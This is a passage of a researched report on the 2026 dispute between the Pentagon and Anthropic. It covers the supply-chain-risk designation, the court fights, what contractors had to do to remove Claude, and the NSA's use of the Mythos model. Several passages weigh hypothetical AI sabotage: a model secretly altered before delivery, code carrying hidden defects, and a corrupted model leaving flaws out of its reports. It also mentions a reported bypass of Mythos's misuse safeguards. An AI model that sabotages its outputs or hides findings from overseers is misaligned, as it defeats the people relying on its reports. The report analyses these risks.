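Michael's statements were consistent with that position. When asked in May whether Anthropic could do anything to return to favour, he answered, "not at the Department of War". In an August interview with Breitbart, which Harici reported, he said the Pentagon was taking months to remove Anthropic's technology from its own systems because they were complicated and it had to do so responsibly. The same reasoning could justify giving contractors longer, although nobody has reported that the official applied it to the Air Force's message.

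The word "absolute" is hard to accept at face value, because Davies had allowed for exceptions from the start and the National Security Agency was using Mythos while the ban was in force.

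## The case made by Anthropic and its supporters

Anthropic objected to the security-threat label and to an order that pushed its products out of every contractor's Pentagon work. It never asked a court to make the Pentagon keep using Claude, a point its lawyers made in the opening sentence of its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit on April 22. The company argued first that it had no means of doing what the Pentagon feared.

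### What Anthropic can do to a model after delivery

The main evidence is a court declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, which the government did not rebut. By his account, Anthropic trains a version of Claude and gives it to the Pentagon or a prime contractor. After cloud providers and the Pentagon test and approve the model, it runs on secure government systems that Anthropic's staff cannot log into. The company has no back door or remote switch, and it cannot read what military users type. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

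A deployed model is also static, so it does not get worse on its own, though Michael's memorandum had warned that it might. Ordinary software often receives small patches, but to change Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, and the Pentagon has to approve it and install it in place of the old one.

If this is right, Anthropic could not have shut Claude off during a raid or vetoed a particular strike. The Maduro episode fits this account, since Anthropic had to ask Palantir whether the military had used Claude.

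The same facts make the company's two limits look rather weak. The usage policy was only a promise by the customer, and the Pentagon was fighting to remove a clause it could probably have broken without Anthropic noticing. If a military unit broke the policy, Anthropic might learn of it only from a leak, and could then complain, sue or refuse to supply the next model.

Anthropic's claim does not rule out substantial influence through training, however. Its lawyers acknowledged that it could influence the military's models, though "only prior to operational deployment". Training gives a model most of its behaviour, including any reluctance to help with certain tasks. That behaviour remains when the model is moved onto a classified network, so it can refuse a request without anyone logging in.

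Anthropic argued that the Pentagon would notice any tampering. Testers give each new model prompts that imitate its intended uses, then compare its answers with those of people and with baseline results for the model. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government offered no evidence that the tests were inadequate. The government had also started an audit of the Anthropic software already on its systems, and did not claim to have found any tampering.

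Michael described ways Anthropic could still affect a model after delivery, and mentioned its security-cleared engineers. Anthropic replied that only the Pentagon could give those engineers access, and that they would work under its supervision. So the company has no access of its own, but the customer may sometimes give its employees access.

The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern", and that Anthropic might secretly alter a model beforehand to reflect its own moral and policy views. Two of the three appeals judges who heard the case in May had a broader worry. Judge Gregory Katsas told Anthropic's lawyer, "You still have this concern that the model is still unpredictable," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

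Anthropic had already argued that all large language models are unpredictable, so unpredictability cannot justify excluding only one company's. It added that a real saboteur would have quietly signed the Pentagon's contract and kept its place in the supply chain. This second argument is a good answer to the charge of deliberate sabotage, but it is less convincing against the fear that Anthropic sincerely trains its values into Claude. That fear was closer to Michael's complaint about contractors using Claude to design weapons.

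### The claim of retaliation

Anthropic argued that Hegseth was using the designation to punish it for criticizing the Pentagon in public, which the First Amendment forbids. To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech caused the response.

Anthropic relied heavily on what officials had written to show that its public statements had led to the measures against it. In his February 27 post, Hegseth accused the company of "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael complained in his memorandum about its public statements and its "brand-building". The announcement came one day after Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic also pointed to the severity of the measures, arguing that an official who only disliked its terms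 could have stopped using Claude.

The timing is less clear than Anthropic suggested. Hegseth had threatened the designation at the private meeting on February 24, two days before Amodei's statement, and he tied the threat to the contract terms. But the dispute was public by then. Amodei had published a long essay in January that discussed surveillance and autonomous weapons, and had given the New York Times an interview on the subject on February 12. News organizations had also been reporting on the negotiations.

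The government's lawyers replied that the case involved a contract dispute, not speech. They said the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms without commenting publicly. They also argued that an agency trying to punish a critic would not have kept negotiating after the critic spoke out.

In March, the government's lawyers told the California court that none of the measures would have been taken if Anthropic had accepted the "any lawful use" clause. Anthropic quoted this as proof that the Pentagon did not really fear sabotage, since signing the clause would not have prevented it. But the statement also helps the government, because it means Hegseth may have been punishing Anthropic for refusing the clause rather than for its public statements.

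To get around this, Anthropic argued that the refusal was itself protected speech. It relied on *Janus*, a 2018 Supreme Court decision that treated a union's positions in bargaining with a government as speech. This is the most ambitious part of its argument, because almost any supplier could describe a disagreement over terms as a matter of principle. Anthropic said the court did not have to protect every such disagreement, because Anthropic is a public-benefit corporation, a company with a declared public purpose as well as a duty to shareholders, and was negotiating over questions of great public importance.

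The government later undercut its March statement. In a filing that the District Court quoted, its lawyers said the Pentagon feared secret changes to the model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights", so a signature would not have settled the matter.

The government also cited an angry note that Amodei sent to his staff on February 27. In it he called the safeguards in OpenAI's Pentagon deal "safety theater" and suggested that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because it had not given Trump "dictator-like praise". The note leaked on March 4, and Amodei apologized for its tone the next day. The note shows how bitter the dispute had become, but Hegseth signed the designation on March 3, the day before the leak, and nothing in the court record suggests that he had seen the note by then.

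Thirty-eight people who work on AI at major companies supported Anthropic in the California case. They warned that the measures would discourage specialists from openly debating the risks of AI. They had a personal stake, since the government could treat their employers the same way.

### Less drastic ways to part

Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. On February 26, Amodei promised to avoid any disruption to military operations during a handover, but Claude would remain available only on the terms Anthropic had proposed, which still included the two limits. After the designation, he offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost, with help from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the transition took and the government allowed it.

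The offer mattered legally because FASCSA, like Section 3252, requires the Pentagon to rule out less intrusive measures first. Anthropic's lawyers listed several that the Pentagon could have tried:

- It could have declined to award or renew contracts with Anthropic.
- It could have set its own acceptance tests and controls for particular missions.
- It could have written contract clauses restricting certain sensitive uses of Claude by contractors and subcontractors.
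- It could have limited the ban to systems that might plausibly involve autonomous killing or domestic mass surveillance.

Under the last of these, the Air Force might have told a manufacturer to keep Claude out of a drone's targeting software but allowed it to stay in a program that schedules engine maintenance. That would have been enough if the two disputed uses were the only problem, but it would not have satisfied an official who thought Anthropic might corrupt any model it delivered.

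Sharon Swingle, a government lawyer, told the D.C. Circuit in May that the Pentagon had used the designation because it had to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). She said there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". Kelly Dunbar, for Anthropic, answered that a department that did not trust the company's model could simply stop doing business with it. Fear of new conditions is a good reason to leave a supplier, but it does not explain the hurry, since the Pentagon had known about Anthropic's restrictions for more than a year and planned to keep using Claude for up to six more months.

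### How much contractors had to remove

Others shared Anthropic's view that the designation could apply only to work on Pentagon contracts. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence. The government's lawyers later took a similar view of how far the designation could extend, telling the D.C. Circuit that contractors could not use Anthropic's products "while working on Department contracts".

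Anthropic had based its reading on Section 3252, but the FASCSA designation is broader. According to TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), a designation under the FASCSA regulations covers anything a company uses in performing the affected contract. That would include asking Claude to check missile code. Anthropic's reading protected a contractor's commercial business but offered little help with the weapons and control software in the July instruction.

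### Former officials, officers and trade associations

On March 5, a group of former defence and national security officials and policy experts wrote to members of Congress expressing "serious concern" about the designation. The group included Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, and retired Air Force, Army and Navy leaders. They wrote that Congress meant the power for "companies beholden to Beijing or Moscow", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk*. They called using it on an American company for keeping its safeguards a "category error".

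The history mostly supports them. When Congress passed FASCSA, its recent examples were Kaspersky, a Russian security software company, and the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE. Anthropic's lawyers knew of only one earlier public use of any part of the law, against a Swiss company with Russian backing. For Section 3252, the Pentagon's own 2012 instructions described a threat from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The last phrase could include a hostile American company, and Michael described Anthropic as one.

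The Pentagon said that day that it would not let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses. Amodei answered that the two limits concerned broad areas of use and gave Anthropic no part in operational decisions. The Pentagon's statement gave a reason for rejecting Anthropic's terms, but not for using a law about sabotage to do so.

Members of both parties criticized the designation. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, called it "a gift to our adversaries". Neil Chilson, a Republican and former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, thought it looked like "massive overreach". By April, those who had backed Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit included the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, former secretaries of the armed services, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians.

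TechNet and three other trade associations, many of whose members sell to the government, filed a joint brief on April 22. They argued that the Pentagon had turned a disagreement over commercial terms into a security finding and skipped the steps that Congress required. If an agency can do that, they wrote, "the procurement framework Congress built protects no one", and companies will reconsider whether government work is worth the risk. They also said that the order's scope was unclear and that the Pentagon had probably violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

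Many of these companies used Claude in products they sold to the government, so they had a commercial interest in the outcome. Their argument would still apply to any supplier. None of these objections would prevent the Pentagon from replacing Claude through ordinary purchasing. The government replied that Anthropic was a special case, and Swingle told the judges that the company had taken an "increasingly hostile posture" in the negotiations. That may reassure contractors that negotiate politely, although the Pentagon decides whether a contractor's conduct is hostile.

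These warnings became more urgent after the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon in September. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A week later, 17 former national security officials, diplomats and intelligence professionals filed a brief in support (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). Some had served in Republican administrations, but the best-known signatories, Avril Haines, Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, had held senior posts under Democratic presidents.

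Anthropic and its supporters argued that the security finding was a pretext, because the Pentagon had announced the penalty on social media before preparing a formal justification. They warned that no other court could revisit the decision, and that a future administration could then use the same process against "any company that falls out of favor".

The former officials also wrote that a lawful process would have examined the two uses Anthropic refused to allow. They said the Pentagon had never explained why it should be able to conduct mass domestic surveillance, or how it could do so legally. The Pentagon gave no immediate comment on the brief, but it had said since February that it planned no such surveillance and objected to a supplier setting the limit. The former officials also wrote that the Pentagon had not reconciled autonomous weapons with an American commitment to keep military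 AI within international law. This point is harder to dismiss by objecting to a supplier's limits, because the commitment would bind the armed forces whatever a supplier's contract allowed.

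## The contractors' position

While Anthropic and the government argued in court, contractors with a September 1 deadline had to work out where they used Claude and what they could safely tell their customers.

The New York Times account of the July instruction gives the demand and the deadline but no procedure. The Air Force Research Laboratory's memo and the forms that lawyers saw that month show what compliance involved in practice:

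1. The company finds every use of Anthropic's products, including any inside software it buys from others.
2. It reports what it finds. AFRL's contractors did this through an online form hosted by Microsoft.
3. It asks its subcontractors and software suppliers the same questions.
4. It removes Claude, installs a substitute if the work needs one, and tests the result.
5. It signs a certification, which is a statement about whether it uses Anthropic products or when it will stop.

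### Finding Claude in other companies' software

A contractor can easily find a subscription it bought from Anthropic, but other uses are harder to find. Departments often adopted AI tools on their own, and some companies may not realize that they rely on Claude, according to National Law Review's *The Government's Attempted Anthropic Ban*, a legal advice article from August 3, 2026.

The difficulty comes from how programs use large language models. Claude usually runs in a data centre, not inside the program that uses it. The program sends it text over a network and receives a reply. A cloud company may offer Claude alongside other developers' models, and a software firm can build a document-search tool on that cloud service and sell it under its own brand.

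If a missile maker buys a tool that a software firm built on an Anthropic model, the missile maker's engineers and accounts department see only the software firm's name. Searching the missile maker's computers for Anthropic software would find nothing. The software firm might also change models in a later update, so an accurate answer in July about whether the tool uses an Anthropic model could be wrong by September.

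Contractors therefore depended on what their suppliers told them. Breaking Defense noted that filing an accurate report could be complicated, even before a company removed any software.

The same problem limits what can be learned from early statements about Claude. On February 25, the Pentagon asked Boeing and Lockheed Martin how much they relied on it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Boeing's defence division had no active contracts with Anthropic, but software it bought from other companies could still have included Claude.

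The law firm Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* warned that contractors had used Claude to draft proposals, write code, review documents and analyse data for federal work. A contractor could reasonably argue that removing Anthropic's products did not mean rewriting finished code, since that code runs without Claude, but it might still have to report that it had used Claude for the work.

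How hard Claude was to replace depended on how a company used it. Some cloud platforms let a customer switch it off and choose another model. Taft's lawyers warned that replacing Claude was "not a simple vendor change" for companies that had built it into their federal work. Scientific American wrote that the hardest part of replacing it in the Pentagon's own systems was reworking everything people had built around the model. Another model may respond differently to the same instructions, so engineers have to adjust them and repeat their tests.

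### What the contracts required

A memo from the Pentagon to its own officials does not automatically change a company's contract. The company's duties come mainly from the clauses in that contract. The government takes many of these clauses from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which covers federal purchasing generally, and the Pentagon's supplement to it (DFARS).

Five clauses matter here. The two from DFARS are based on Section 3252 and the three from FAR on FASCSA.

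| Clause | Where it appears | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| DFARS 252.239-7017 | Invitations to bid on information technology for national security systems | No action; it warns bidders that the Pentagon may exclude risky suppliers and use non-public intelligence to do so |
| DFARS 252.239-7018 | Contracts for that technology | The company must "mitigate supply chain risk" in what it supplies |
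| FAR 52.204-28 | Contracts through which several agencies can buy | The company must promptly remove a product banned across the government when the contracting officer tells it to |
| FAR 52.204-29 | Invitations to bid | By bidding, the company states that it has made a reasonable inquiry and will not supply or use banned products, unless it discloses them |
| FAR 52.204-30 | Contracts and subcontracts | The company must keep banned products out of its work on the contract, watch for new bans, report any use and pass these duties on to subcontractors |

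DFARS's *252.239-7018 Supply Chain Risk* (2022) requires contractors to mitigate supply chain risk, but it sets no deadline and does not explain what counts as mitigation. A contractor might comply by deleting Claude, or perhaps by keeping Claude away from sensitive code and checking its output. The clause was also a weak basis for a demand about Anthropic in July, because a court had blocked the Section 3252 designation.

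FAR's *52.204-30 Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act Orders* (2023) is much more specific. At least every three months, a company must search the government's contractor database, SAM.gov, for new "FASCSA orders". If an order could affect its supply chain, the company must make a "reasonable inquiry", which means looking for relevant information it already has. The clause expressly does not require an internal or outside audit.

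If the company finds that it used a banned product on the contract, it must report this within three business days. The report identifies the contract, the product and the supplier, and includes any readily available information about mitigation. Within another ten business days, the company must explain how it tried to prevent the use and what more it will do.

If the government issues an order after inviting bids, the order bars use of the product on that contract only once the government adds the order to the invitation or the contract. The reporting duty can begin earlier, so a company with an older contract might have had to report its use of Claude before the clause required it to stop.

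However, the clause probably did not apply to Anthropic. It covers only formal FASCSA orders, and *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley, had found none against Anthropic by that spring. On a literal reading, Hegseth's designation did not trigger these duties because it was made under a different part of the law.

Other lawyers were more cautious. Mayer Brown told contractors in July that the designation "may trigger" the duties to inquire, report and mitigate. A&O Shearman thought some duties persisted after the California injunction. Many contractors would probably have followed the cautious advice anyway, since filing an unnecessary report would usually harm them less than failing to file a required one.

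Finding the right clause was also becoming harder. In July, the Department of War told contracting officers in its *Class Deviation* (2026) to use rewritten and renumbered rules on supply chain security. A company that searched a newer contract only for the old clause numbers could miss a similar duty under a new number.

### The demands that arrived in July

Some large contractors had started warning their suppliers in the spring. In April, the drone maker General Atomics told its suppliers in a notice, *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026), that the Pentagon's restriction applied to "all Defense Industrial Base (DIB) contracts". The company asked them to review their orders and take any steps needed to comply.

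General Atomics also told suppliers that nothing in the notice authorized them to depart from the terms of their orders. Suppliers were therefore under pressure to act, but without a contract change that might entitle them to more money or time.

By July, the requests had become more detailed and less consistent. Mayer Brown found that some government offices wanted companies only to confirm current use, while others wanted a written promise to remove the software by a certain date. One type of form had boxes for a company to tick that it "does" or "does not" use Anthropic products on a contract. Some of these forms were so badly worded that a company could arguably tick either box.

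Prime contractors often sent their suppliers longer questionnaires, asking whether they used Claude directly, whether lower-level suppliers used it, and whether anything they delivered relied on it. Some contractors also asked whether suppliers planned to adopt Anthropic products and how quickly they could remove any they already used.

Several prime contractors wrote their own certifications, with terms that sometimes differed from the government's request. One version required a subcontractor either to certify that a comprehensive audit of its systems and suppliers had found no Anthropic products, or to admit using them and promise to remove them all by a fixed date. The first option required the kind of audit that the federal clause expressly left out.

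A prime contractor had good reason to ask for so much, because its own answer to the government depended on what its suppliers told it, and a signed form gave it some protection if that answer was wrong. But a small supplier with several large customers might have to satisfy several versions of the same demand, and had less power to negotiate the wording.

Many of the questionnaires cited the False Statements Act, which makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a false statement about something important in a federal matter. An honest mistake is not normally a crime under the law, but Mayer Brown warned that careless or incomplete answers could cause serious trouble. A manager who certified that an audit had taken place when nobody had done one would be in a much worse position than one whose supplier had misled them.

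Mayer Brown advised companies to answer narrowly, naming the contract, the product and the systems they had checked, and stating any assumptions. A company that planned to keep Claude for other work could explain why that use fell outside the request. The firm also advised companies to ask for the legal basis of an unclear demand before making changes they could not undo.

The firm also told contractors to record the extra labour, delays and technical problems that removal caused. These records might support a claim for an equitable adjustment, which is a change in a contract's price or schedule to compensate a company for changes to its work. A company that dropped Claude on its own initiative would have a weaker claim than one with a written direction from its contracting officer.

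### An invented example

A hypothetical company with 80 employees writes software for checking aircraft sensors. It supplies two prime contractors. Prime A has a Navy contract, and Prime B has an Air Force contract. All the figures below are also invented, but the two forms resemble those Mayer Brown described.

Three engineers at the company use Claude, through a cloud service, to write test programs for Prime B. Managers don't know of anyone using Claude on Prime A's job, but the team on that job uses a document-search tool from an outside supplier. The supplier has not replied to a question about which AI model the tool runs on. The company also uses Claude to answer emails from airline customers.

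In July, Prime A asks the company to tick whether it "does" or "does not" use Anthropic products in performing the contract. The company does not know, because the search tool may use Claude, so it should not simply tick "does not". It can truthfully write that it made a reasonable inquiry, found no use and is still waiting for an answer from one supplier, which it names. It does not have to mention the airline emails, because they are not part of Prime A's contract.

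Prime B's form offers a choice between certifying that an audit found no Anthropic products and promising to remove them from the whole company by September 1. The company cannot truthfully choose the first because its engineers use Claude, and it cannot honestly promise the second if it plans to keep Claude for the airline emails. It offers instead to remove Claude from Prime B's work by September 1, and Prime B accepts that narrower promise.

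By mid-August, employees have spent 100 hours searching for Claude and filling out forms, and 150 hours moving the test programs to another model and checking them. At $120 an hour, this has cost $30,000. The company expects to need another 50 hours, or $6,000, to finish.

Prime B then forwards the stand-by message. The message does not return the $30,000 or affect Prime A's Navy contract. On a strict reading, it may not cover the engineers' tool, which does not connect to Air Force systems. The company must also keep its promise to Prime B unless Prime B releases it, preferably in writing.

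If Prime B releases the company, it could stop the changeover and save up to $6,000. But it would then have to manage a half-finished changeover, and the Air Force had warned that its guidance could change again. Many managers would probably finish the changeover, in which case the reversal would have saved the company nothing, even though it technically allowed the company to keep Claude.

Recovering the $30,000 would also be difficult. The company has no contract with the Air Force, so it would have to ask Prime B for an adjustment, and Prime B might then seek the money from the Air Force. The 150 hours of replacement work would probably be easier to claim than the 100 hours of searching, since the contract may already require the company to make inquiries and report what it finds.

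### What companies did and said

The first companies to drop Claude did so months before the July instruction. In early March, Alexander Harstrick of J2 Ventures, which invests in defence start-ups, said that ten of its companies had "backed off" using Claude for defence work and were replacing it. He explained that most of the firm's companies worked on large defence contracts and were "very strict in their interpretation of the requirements" (McNamee, *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*).

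Reuters' *Defense contractors, like Lockheed, seen removing Anthropic's AI after Trump ban* (2026), published on March 3, reported that government contracting and technology attorneys expected companies to comply even though the ban might fail in court. The companies wanted a share of the Pentagon's trillion-dollar annual budget. A start-up that depends on military customers could lose most of its income if it misjudged the ban, while changing AI models might take a few weeks of work. It could drop Claude without believing that Claude was dangerous or that the order was legal.

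Lockheed Martin spoke more openly than the other large manufacturers. In March it said it would follow the direction of the president and the Pentagon and look to other suppliers of language models, according to an Associated Press report in The Republic. It expected "minimal impacts" at the time, and its spokesperson repeated this to the Times in August.

Lockheed's statements are poor evidence of what removal involved. The company first made the prediction before it could have finished the work, and in August it was still describing what it expected. It also had good reason to reassure investors and the Pentagon. It did not say how many of its programs had used Claude or whether it had removed Claude from them.

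Most other contractors have said little. The Times, in its article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, suggested that they may be afraid of angering their biggest customer. They may also be quiet because military contracts often restrict what a company can disclose, or because publicly describing their use of Claude could attract more questions about it. Some may have barely used Claude and so had little to say.

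Trade associations were more willing to object. TechNet and three other groups filed a brief in support of Anthropic, which let companies raise concerns without criticizing the Pentagon under their own names. The brief is better evidence that the industry worried about the precedent than that any particular manufacturer wanted to keep Claude.

No contractor appears to have published what it spent to find and replace Anthropic's products, and there is no public estimate for the industry. A company would have little reason to report this spending separately unless it was large, and any requests for compensation would normally stay between the company and its customer. Without figures, it is impossible to tell whether the July instruction was expensive for the large contractors or mostly a nuisance.

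### Legal advice after the reversal

Neither the stand-by message nor the legal advice available to contractors settled what they should do. In April, *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit*, published on JD Supra, told companies that the ban still applied to covered Pentagon work. The August article in the National Law Review described the restrictions mainly as something courts might bring back, and did not mention that the FASCSA designation was still in force.

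Even so, the article's practical advice was sensible. It told companies that they did not necessarily have to abandon Claude, but should know where they used it and have a substitute ready. It also recommended rules on who could approve Claude for government work and what information employees could enter into it.

The California court ruled for Anthropic in late August. On September 3, Emil Michael warned companies in writing that Anthropic was still a designated supply chain risk at the Pentagon "and for the Defense Industrial Base", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). He did not mention the Air Force's message, so a contractor reading both could reasonably wonder which to follow.

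The D.C. Circuit's ruling on September 25 strengthened Michael's position. Blank Rome's lawyers then wrote in Law360 that contractors should consider dropping Anthropic's products altogether, which went further than the designation required.

A company that bans Claude completely in its own operations can answer many different forms without first deciding whether each use counts as Pentagon work, though it would still have to check its suppliers. For a company that sells mostly to the military, this may be worth losing Claude for its other work. A manufacturer with a large civilian business would give up much more, and could instead keep its military and civilian work on separate systems.

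The D.C. Circuit's broad reading of FASCSA could also make contractors more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. If so, the public may learn even less about what later removal orders cost contractors.

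## The case for keeping Mythos

While contractors searched their systems for Claude, the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's classified networks. It is part of the Pentagon, which had banned Anthropic. Senior NSA officials and others in the government argued that the military would be less safe without Mythos.

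### What Mythos does

Anthropic announced the first version, Mythos Preview, in early April 2026, about a month after Hegseth signed the designation. The company called it a general-purpose language model that was "strikingly capable at computer security tasks", according to Engadget's *The NSA is reportedly using Anthropic's new model Mythos*. Anthropic also said Mythos could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and help people without expertise create sophisticated attacks, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*.

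A software maker can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about. Someone who finds the flaw can report it, or keep it secret and use it to break into computers that run the software. A model that can find flaws is therefore useful to both defenders and attackers.

Because of this, Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. It gave the model to about 40 organizations but named only 12, according to Axios. The organizations mostly used it to look for weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic later expanded the programme, Project Glasswing, to roughly 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

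The announcement came just after the Pentagon barred itself from using Anthropic's products. "Panic set in," a former official told the New York Times in the August article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

### Why the NSA wanted it

Senior NSA officials argued that finding and patching vulnerabilities in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without Mythos. Defense One reported that in June Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, described a conversation about this work with the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd. According to Warner, Mythos had broken into nearly all of "our classified systems" within hours.

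The Economist's defence editor later wrote that, according to a US official, Warner had misunderstood and the work was part of a red-team exercise, in which authorized testers attack a system so that its owner can fix the weaknesses they find. *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) also reported that a US official had described a test, not an outside breach.

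Mythos found flaws in classified systems, but testers often start with access or knowledge that an outsider lacks. Without knowing how the testers set up this exercise, it is hard to judge how easily a foreign hacker with the same model could have got in.

The NSA also wanted to know whether Mythos could get into other countries' networks. According to TechRepublic, the Financial Times reported that the agency first used the model on its own systems, then looked for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's, and then began exploring offensive operations. Paganini (2026), summarizing the same reporting in *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*, wrote that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the agency to help. It was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations or only helped set up and customize the model.

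These two uses can conflict. If Mythos finds a flaw in a program that both American and Chinese agencies run, reporting it protects the American agencies but may close a way into the Chinese network.

### How the exception developed

Axios first reported on April 19 that the NSA was using Mythos Preview despite the ban. It cited two unnamed sources, one of whom said the model was also in wider use within the Pentagon. US officials later confirmed to the Times that the NSA had access to the model.

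Two days before that report, Amodei had met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to discuss how the government might use Mythos. Even officials who disliked Anthropic conceded that its tools could help national security, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Axios reported that by the end of April, agencies across the government wanted the model and the White House was working on a plan to bring Anthropic back, but key people at the Pentagon were still firmly opposed.

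Michael responded by distinguishing the model from the company. On May 1 he told CNBC that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, but he called Mythos "a separate national security moment", DW reported. At a Politico security summit soon afterwards, he said that Anthropic would not be "a vendor to the Department of War", but that agencies would use Mythos and OpenAI's models to find and patch their vulnerabilities. He said this was "sort of a different category", because the government was "using them to figure out what they can do", according to MeriTalk.

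At the same event, Representative Jim Himes of Connecticut, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned that a long fight with Anthropic could become "a massive liability for United States national security".

Michael's distinction makes sense for an evaluation, because a government should test a model that could break into its networks even if it never plans to buy it. But the NSA's arrangement soon looked more like an ordinary purchase. In late May, US officials said that Wiles had authorized the agency to keep using Mythos and that the government was finalizing a classified contract with Anthropic, according to *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), another Times article, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Because the NSA is part of the Pentagon, that contract would make Anthropic a Pentagon vendor in the ordinary sense.

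The terms were also awkward for Hegseth, because the government was preparing to accept a restriction much like one of the two that Anthropic had refused to drop in February. The officials said that the contract left out the "any lawful use" clause and would prevent the NSA from using the model on Americans' data. The NSA could accept this limit more easily than the rest of the military, because the law already bars it from gathering intelligence inside the United States. The White House hoped to use the contract as a template for agreements with other companies.

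In one paragraph of a June national security memorandum known as NSPM-11, Trump ordered agencies to end contracts with uncooperative AI companies but allowed limited waivers where a contract was "necessary to responsibly steward United States national security", according to Breaking Defense's *How the Commerce crackdown on Anthropic could impact the Pentagon* (2026).

### The June export order

On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", from two new models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) identified them as Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 was a newer version of Mythos, and Fable 5 was available to the public.

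Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export. The order therefore covered Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the engineers who had developed Mythos.

Amazon had reportedly told the government that it had found a way around the safeguards against misuse. Anthropic answered that the safeguards still largely worked and that it could easily fix the gap. Anthropic could not tell which users of its public product were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening. The next day, Hegseth posted that the Pentagon had kicked Anthropic "out of our building—forever" three months earlier, although the NSA was reportedly still using Mythos.

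On June 19, some NSA analysts learned that they would lose access too, according to Defense One. It is unclear how much access the agency kept. Experts told Breaking Defense that the order probably did not affect the preview version, and one of Defense One's sources said the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements. But the official who disputed Warner's account said that the agency's red teams had lost access to Mythos because their permission came through Project Glasswing.

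The Commerce Department let some "trusted" American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

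Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told Breaking Defense that the order looked like part of a "vendetta" even if the security concern was real. However, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Officials therefore seem to have worried about other companies' powerful models too, though they treated Anthropic more harshly.

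Michael had feared that Anthropic would cut the military off at a critical moment, but this interruption began with a government order. It still supports his broader point about depending on one company, because the NSA would have had less to worry about if it had already been using a second model of similar ability.

### Whether the exception contradicts the ban

By August, the Pentagon had barred its staff from using Claude for intelligence analysis or writing code. The NSA could still use versions of Mythos on what officials called an "experimental" basis. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, called the agency's use of Mythos alongside the ban "a telling contradiction".

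A department that distrusted Anthropic could reasonably ban Claude from analysis and coding but still use Mythos to look for flaws, especially on an isolated copy of a network. The danger of an untrusted model depends on how people use its answers. An engineer can check whether a flaw reported by Mythos exists, and a false report mostly wastes time. But an analyst can't fully check Claude's summary of a thousand intercepted messages without reading them all, and code that Claude writes could put a hidden defect in a weapon.

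Such a trial would still carry some risk, since a corrupted model could find a serious flaw and leave it out of its report. The NSA could reduce this risk by having its own experts and other models search the same systems. The risk would be greater if the agency treated a clean report from Mythos as proof that a network was safe.

The NSA's reported work with Anthropic is harder to reconcile with Michael's warnings about sabotage. He had named Anthropic's security-cleared engineers as one way the company might affect a model after delivery, yet several of them were working inside the agency. The NSA was also using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks, where a sabotaged tool might expose an operation. Officials who seriously expected sabotage would have had good reason to keep Anthropic away from this work.

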